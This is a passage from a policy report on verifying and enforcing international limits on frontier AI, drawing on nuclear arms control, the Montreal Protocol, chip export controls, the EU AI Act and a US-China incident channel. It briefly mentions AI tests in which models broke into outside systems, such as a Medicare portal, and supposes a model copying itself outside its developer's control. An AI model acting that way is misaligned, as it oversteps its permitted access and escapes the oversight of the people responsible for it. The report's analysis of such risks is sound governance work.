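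How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A state project could choose its staff carefully and watch them. Inspectors could also interview researchers, though some would lie and others would be afraid to speak.

People matter even more to verification if a treaty restricts research, because work on a new training method can begin with very little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions. These checks would intrude much further into researchers' lives than counting chips would.

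### How soon the methods could be ready

| Method | Main requirement | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Reports from owners and manufacturers | Less than a year |
| Satellite detection | None from the country observed | Now, for large sites |
| Counting chips on site | Access for inspectors | Less than a year |
| Chips that report their location | Keys that a government cannot steal | 2–4 years |
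| Secure devices beside existing chips | Brief access to each chip | 2–3 years |
| Security built into new AI chips | Redesigned chips | 3–5 years, then over a year to spread |
| Repeating logged work | A data centre both sides trust | Years of research |
| Shared evaluations | Confidential computing and better tests | Basic versions soon |
| Whistleblower programmes | Legal protection and a safe channel | Now |

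Most of these estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024). Some of the devices they estimated were about two years away would be arriving now if governments had funded a serious effort then. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that only a small group of engineers was working on the technology in August 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* recounts that in July, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support such work.

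The kind of treaty that is possible depends on which verification tools are ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because it is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a chip is off than to confirm what it is doing. With better tools, companies could keep serving their customers during a pause. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, estimates that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Its outlook for AI in weapons and other mobile devices is much less hopeful.

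### Inspection and secrecy

Inspection could expose a developer's training methods and model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some data centres also do military or intelligence work.

Even simple measurements can reveal secrets. Daley notes that a monitor who checks the size of training runs could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its weak points are. Better AI tools would let inspectors learn more from the same data, including data they had stored for years. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further inspections.

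Several proposals aim to give inspectors only the information they need. A device could report only whether a run exceeded the limit. Sealed power meters could record energy use without reading any code. The two sides could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre and use it to repeat logged work or test models. Daley adds that the inspected government should be able to audit what the monitors collected and kept.

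These precautions limit verification, because a power meter that cannot read code cannot prove what the code did. A reasonable compromise would be to count chips and measure energy use everywhere, and to examine code only in the neutral data centre when the chip and energy figures are inconsistent. Daley considers it unproven that any such system could keep its secrets from a hostile state.

Military sites are the hardest case. Governments will probably insist on exempting some of them, but the size of the exemption matters. If inspectors are barred from examining 3,200 chips, they cannot rule out a run of 10^25 operations on them in 90 days. A treaty could limit this risk by capping the number of exempt chips and letting inspectors count them without asking what the chips are used for.

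### What a tribunal could decide

A tribunal could probably determine how many chips a declared site had, whether they were running, whether a developer gave notice on time and whether it tested the same version it released. It could often rule that a site was too small for the run in question. If logs, power readings and reruns of the work all agreed, it could also estimate the size of a declared run, though perhaps not precisely enough to decide a case near the threshold.

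Other claims would remain in dispute. The tribunal could find that inspectors had discovered no secret data centre, or that a model had shown no dangerous abilities in tests, but neither finding would prove that there were none. Evidence of a hidden site might come from a spy agency that refused to reveal its source. Whether two stages of training count as one run is a question of law, and better sensors would not help to settle it.

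The parties would also have to agree on how much doubt about compliance to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements. An AI treaty could specify the smallest hidden training run that inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it and with what probability. A tribunal could then judge the evidence against a standard that both governments had accepted before the dispute.

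A treaty can make some cases easier to decide by making refusal to cooperate a breach in itself, an option Baker and colleagues mention. If the host had to admit inspectors within 24 hours and kept them out for a week, the tribunal could rule against it without knowing what was in the building.

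## What nuclear control shows about inspection and punishment

Governments have tried harder to link inspection to punishment in nuclear technology than in any other field. Their first attempt, in 1946, was much more radical than the system they eventually built.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission. Only the United States then had atomic bombs. Consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the State Department. They did not think inspection would be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed.

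The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946 in a speech published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Baruch left most mining and refining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators. The Australian minister Evatt quoted him in a cable home, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy, but delegates still privately called the idea "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

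The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a three-page text, published as the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months. According to the newspaper report *Soviet’s Proposal*, Gromyko wanted to keep the veto and have each state punish violators within its own borders.

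Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would begin by opening its uranium resources to a survey, while the United States kept making bombs until a late stage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its research and its uranium, and would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with little assurance that nobody else was building any.

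The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority, and it feared that inspectors could show American bombers where to strike. That fear was reasonable, because several American generals and commentators argued for a preventive attack in the late 1940s, and one obstacle to such an attack was that the US military didn't know where the targets were.

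At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as effectively a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs as long as a war was possible. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

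The quarrel over the veto may have mattered less than either side thought. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with anything up to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Their argument is convincing for great powers, but the Council's sanctions can do real damage to a smaller country, so a veto that blocks them matters.

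*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning. But the plan also shows that a government with a monopoly on a powerful technology can officially propose to give it up, which would have seemed absurd a year earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single episode and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

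### From declaration to sanctions

Governments later settled for inspection without international ownership. They founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. It works as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the plants that use it.
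2. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind.
3. If the figures don't match, or the state refuses access, the agency's director general reports this to its 35-member Board of Governors.
4. The Board can find the state in non-compliance, tell it to put things right and report it to the Security Council.
5. The Council can then demand cooperation or impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

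The agency defines what it is trying to detect. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much unused material within about a month. Inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

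The result is never exactly zero, because measurements are imperfect. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so the agency also relies on cameras and continuous monitoring at such plants.

The safeguards system is cheap. In recent years the agency has spent about €150 million a year on safeguards, from a regular budget of a little over €400 million. The safeguards spending is well under half the $450 million a year estimated earlier for resident inspectors at fifty AI data centres. The agency's inspectors spend around 14,000 days a year in the field and cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of about eleven days each.

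For a long time the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. About 140 states now apply it, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

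The Board has used its power to report states to the Security Council only a few times:

| State | Year | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach and continued the disarmament it had already ordered |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had disclosed the old one's breach |
| North Korea | 1993 | Called on it to comply |
| North Korea | 2003 | Imposed no sanctions until after its first nuclear test, in 2006 |
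| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its programme |
| Iran | 2006 | Demanded that it stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |
| Iran | 2026 | Unlikely to act, because Russia and China oppose the referral |

Only the 2006 referral of Iran led fairly directly to new sanctions. Inspectors have found violations more reliably than the Council has punished them.

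### North Korea

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing less than 100 grams. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only called on North Korea to comply.

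The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first referral. By 2017 it had carried out six tests, and many analysts now estimate that it has around fifty warheads.

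The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test and tightened them repeatedly until 2017, with Chinese and Russian votes. The sanctions came too late to prevent the bomb and have not persuaded North Korea to give it up. Earlier punishment might have worked better, but China feared that the North Korean state would collapse on its border, and a military attack would have risked North Korean artillery fire on Seoul.

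The sanctions have no end date, so the Council would have to vote to lift them, and the United States could veto that. The panel of experts that reported on violations needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed the next month. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) points out that the panel's last report had described Russia's own violations. Russia had wanted an end date for the sanctions, but it also had an obvious interest in stopping the panel's reports.

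### Iran and the reversed veto

Iran built thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, despite the sanctions that followed the 2006 referral. But those sanctions, together with harsher American and European measures against its banks and oil sales, helped persuade Iran to negotiate. In the 2015 agreement with the Council's five permanent members and Germany, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, to enrich it to no more than 3.67%, and to accept close inspection. The Council lifted its sanctions in return.

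The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore included a snapback, a rule under which the old sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted:

1. A government that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council that Iran has seriously broken it.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
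3. If it does not, the earlier sanctions resolutions come back into force.

This reversed the usual voting rule. Keeping sanctions off now required a resolution with nine votes and no veto, so Britain, France or the United States could restore them alone by vetoing it. Russia and China could vote against the sanctions but could not stop them.

The limits took effect in January 2016, and for more than two years inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was respecting the main ones. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Inspection had worked, but it could not preserve an agreement that one party no longer wanted. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, most Council members replied that it had no right to do so because it had left the agreement.

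On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined. Later that month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

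Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed with four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

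Russia and China refused to recognise them. They argued that the three European governments had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. Russia added that the resolution behind the agreement had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the subject, Anadolu reported. The snapback could restore a legal duty but could not make two great powers carry it out. This weakens the arms ban in particular, because Russia and China are among the most likely sellers.

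The snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, nine days before the panel's mandate ran out, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend it for a year. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts "would have shined the light" on prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners. Global Issues reported that China's representative blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the agreement and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations.

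The sanctions therefore remain in force with no independent UN panel to report who is breaking them. The 2015 negotiators made sure that a veto could not block the sanctions' return, but a veto could still block the panel's appointment or renewal. A future treaty could avoid this by giving its monitors a mandate that lasts as long as the sanctions do.

Russia and China accepted the snapback in 2015 to punish a third country. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto over its own punishment, and it refused. The United States and China might similarly accept an automatic penalty for an AI developer in a smaller state, but neither has ever agreed to let the Council penalize it automatically.

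### What the inspectors know about Iran now

Before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's 25-kilogram "significant quantities". This is consistent with the estimate by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

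Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all of its enriched uranium is. On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The board's thirty-fifth member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral and called it legally baseless. Iran said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", though its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered to accept verification as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

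By mid-November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This does not mean that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies that it is.

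Iran's main argument against readmitting the inspectors resembles the Soviet argument of 1946. Iran says there is no guarantee that the United States, as a Board member, won't use inspection data to plan further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four Western powers on the Board answer that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out and accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran has a motive to hide its uranium, but its fear has a basis, since two governments bombed its sites while it was still admitting inspectors.

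The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They also ended the inspections that inspectors had relied on to track how much uranium the country had and where it was. An AI treaty that allowed strikes on suspicious data centres would also risk ending inspections, and a government could rebuild a data centre elsewhere much faster than an enrichment plant.

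### How much inspection has achieved

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. No country has tested its first bomb while a member of the treaty in good standing and under inspection.

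Several states also gave up nuclear weapons or work that could have led to them. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, and IAEA inspectors then checked its records and material. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry and set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

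Inspection caused few of these decisions. South Africa's government was about to lose power and no longer feared a Soviet-backed attack. Libya wanted an end to its isolation, and American and British intelligence had exposed its purchases, which the IAEA had missed. Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection. In the 1970s, the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret work. States determined to build a bomb often stayed out of the treaty, so its members' record is better than inspection alone would have made it.

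Inspection has mostly helped countries believe that their rivals are showing restraint. Brazil could give up a weapons option more safely when it could see that Argentina had done the same. Inspection also forces a cheating state to build a second, secret supply of nuclear material, which takes years and may give other countries time to react. In Iraq, inspectors with unusually strong powers from the Security Council dismantled the nuclear programme in the 1990s. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The finding was correct, but the United States invaded anyway, partly on the claim that Iraq had restarted the programme.

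### How AI differs from nuclear material

The scarce ingredients of a nuclear bomb are plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which only large, specialised plants can produce. Advanced chips are also hard to make, and even fewer companies make them. But governments tend to overestimate how long scarcity will protect them. American officials tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium and believed that the Soviet Union lacked enough of its own. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

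Scarcity also helps inspectors for less time in AI than in nuclear control. The IAEA can account for plutonium because a kilogram of it can be in only one place. Inspectors could keep similar accounts of chips and the hours they run, but not of a finished model, because anyone who has the file can copy it. They would therefore have to catch a dangerous model before it leaves the data centre, whereas nuclear material can be kept under seal for decades after it leaves the reactor.

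Nuclear work is easier to detect than AI development. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and sensors around the world detect test explosions. Satellites can spot a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Hiroshima also made the danger of nuclear weapons plain. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI accidents may seem subtle or fantastic by comparison, so governments may have to agree on controls before the public is persuaded they are necessary.

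In 1946 nobody knew what nuclear energy would be worth commercially, so strict control would have cost existing businesses very little. AI is already a major economic technology, and a ban on its most capable forms would hurt companies and customers at once. But AI's economic value could also give countries a reason to accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and access to advanced AI might be a more attractive reward.

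States built and funded the early nuclear industry, and an inspector usually dealt with a government or a heavily regulated utility. Private companies develop most frontier AI and will keep advancing it whatever governments do, as Zaidi and Dafoe observe. Governments can license those companies, as they already license private nuclear operators. But inspectors would see trade secrets that AI companies rely on to compete for customers, and the companies have money to lobby against the rules.

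The nuclear system has also had time to develop. Eleven years passed between the Baruch Plan and the founding of the IAEA, and another forty before the Additional Protocol filled the gap that Iraq had exploited. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changed over those decades, so the agency could keep the same definition of a significant quantity, whereas a limit on training compute could be out of date within a year or two.

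Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can strike back after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. That would make a limit on AI harder to keep, because a government that cheated could keep gaining from it. Even in the nuclear case, the superpowers took a long time to stop building, going from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

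## How AI rules could be enforced without the Security Council

A government that is thinking of breaking a rule on frontier AI has to weigh what it would gain against what it might lose. It has a reason to comply if

*d* × *p* × *L* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that others detect the breach, *p* the chance that they punish a detected breach, *L* the loss from the punishment, and *G* the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a government and the punishment would cost it $30 billion.

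| Who cheats, and how | Detection | Punishment | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state, at a large site | 80% | 50% | $12 billion | Yes |
| Small state, at a well-hidden site | 20% | 50% | $3 billion | No |
| Permanent member, at a large site | 80% | 1% | $0.24 billion | No |
| Permanent member, with perfect inspection | 100% | 1% | $0.3 billion | No |

Even a 1% chance of punishment is a generous estimate if the Security Council has to impose it, because the Council has never sanctioned one of its permanent members. At 1%, the penalty would have to reach $1.25 trillion to deter the large training run. Better inspection would barely help, because the chance of punishment would still be so small.

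The condition leaves out the possibility that a state suffers even if it complies. If *f* is the chance of that, cheating adds only the difference to its expected loss, and the condition becomes

(*d* × *p* − *f*) × *L* > *G*

With *f* at 30%, the small state's expected extra loss at a large site falls from $12 billion to $3 billion, and the threat no longer deters it. A threat therefore works best when the governments behind it can credibly promise not to punish a state that follows the rules. The gain is also hard to estimate. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance may accept almost any economic loss.

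### Trade measures written into a treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best test of enforcement through trade. Its members had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the same limits.

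A country that stayed out therefore lost both suppliers and customers. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992 and is the usual example of a country that the trade rules pushed to join. But members had also agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined only after that. By 2009 every UN member had joined. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the trade rules and how much to the fund.

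Members that break the protocol face a separate procedure:

1. Another member, the secretariat or the state itself reports the problem.
2. A committee of ten members examines it and recommends a response.
3. The meeting of all members decides. It can offer help, issue a warning or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the chemicals. No state has a veto.

In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties to the Montreal Protocol, over Russia's objections, allowed it to export CFCs only to a few former Soviet states and tied foreign aid to its progress. Russia stopped production by the end of 2000, after donors helped pay to close the factories. Russia accepted this outside penalty despite being a permanent member of the Security Council, but it was short of money at the time and had little to gain from an outdated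 chemical.

In a later case, scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019, without any trade penalty.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members, as the certification design does, but the ban would be harder to apply. A customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an engineer designed it with an unlicensed AI model. The protocol's members faced the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, and decided in 1993 that a ban on such goods was impractical. Blocking direct sales of AI services would be easier,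 but users could still get around the block or download a model that its developer had published.

The politics were also easier in 1987. The United States wanted the Montreal Protocol, and its largest CFC producer, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. With an AI treaty, the United States is the country most likely to stay out, and a ban on American AI would hurt the countries that imposed it, even if it survived a challenge at the WTO.

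### Chips and the machines that make them

Governments that control the supply of advanced chips can withhold them from a state that breaks the rules. The United States has the most control because its companies design most of these chips and its export law applies to foreign factories that use American technology. It still needs help from the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment, and from Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips and their memory.

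In November 2026 the United States closed a large gap in its export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could legally rent them in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, announced a rule to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

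The rule sets that level at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 such chips. At 40% utilisation, they could perform

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations

in 90 days. The United States already requires licences, in other words, at about the scale that an AI treaty might regulate. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

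Finding violations can take years. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials began investigating it in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported on 24 November 2026 that the United States had added the company to its export blacklist.

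China has been replacing American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the company had about 95% of China's advanced AI chip market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28% (TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia still shipped 678,000 of these chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier (China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls*, 2026).

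Some of the decline is China's own choice. Chinese companies need their government's approval to import Nvidia chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200, the best chip the United States will license for China, has attracted few orders. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. He may be right about the most demanding work, since Li (2026) also found in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia is ahead in training the largest models. But each year of controls gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips, which weakens any later threat to cut off supplies.

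China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and in 2025 it restricted their export in response to American tariffs. That November, China suspended its newest limits, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended American export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. By September 2026, supplies had still not returned to the level the United States wanted, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

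A chip embargo is also slow, because the target keeps the chips it has. If its rivals doubled their computing power every year, the target's computing power relative to theirs would fall to one-eighth of its original level after three years. But if training efficiency tripled every year, as the draft halt treaty assumes, the target's old chips could by then do the equivalent of 27 times as much training. An embargo would therefore make a violator fall behind its rivals, but would not keep it below a fixed limit on capability.

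The main weakness is political. The present controls protect the American lead and apply whether or not China follows any safety rule. In the deterrence condition, *f* is high because China loses access to the best chips even if it behaves well. The controls could enforce a treaty only if the United States promised to relax them when China complied, but both parties in Congress want them tighter. Other countries also could not easily use the controls against the United States, because Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American military support.

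### Access to the European market

The European Union can enforce AI rules on companies by controlling access to its market. A developer that wants to sell a general-purpose AI model to the EU's 450 million people must follow the AI Act, wherever it is based. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations have extra duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, ordering developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly sales.

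The first cases may concern the summer's break-ins. In October, the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

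The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the law covers the break-ins. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's interpretation seems sensible as policy, since a test that attacks an outside company is no longer confined to the laboratory. But if the courts disagree, the EU will have little power over the stage of development when these accidents happened.

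The fines may also be too small. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, so a fine alone would not deter it from skipping a safeguard to save $10 billion. A ban from the European market would hurt more. If Europe provided a fifth of its sales, the company would lose $10 billion in sales a year. But a ban would also deprive European businesses of a tool they use every day, which makes the threat less believable.

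The European Commission's case against the social network X under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, suggests how a case might go. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later. Within weeks, the American government responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. It has also threatened tariffs over European rules on American technology companies.

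The EU can enforce the AI Act without American or Chinese consent, which makes punishment much more likely than in the Security Council. But it has power only over companies that want European customers, so a Chinese laboratory that sells only at home can ignore the Act. The EU also cannot fine the American government, and the Act does not cover military systems.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

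If the two leading powers agreed on a rule, they could apply it to most frontier developers through their own laws. They took a first step during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

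Neither the United States nor China has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That standard might leave out a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal.

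By mid-November the governments had still not explained who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in 1971, eight years after they set up their hotline, by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A similar agreement on AI could list a few events that require an alert, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control or breaking into a power grid.

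A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should also let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

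It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. On 24 November, a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described the round as due that month. US and Chinese negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Those talks may explain why both governments called the November meeting the "next" one. An earlier official dialogue on AI, under President Joe Biden, met only once, in Geneva in May 2024.

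The Shenzhen summit produced two broader statements. Trump said he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has explained how either country could check that the other was complying.

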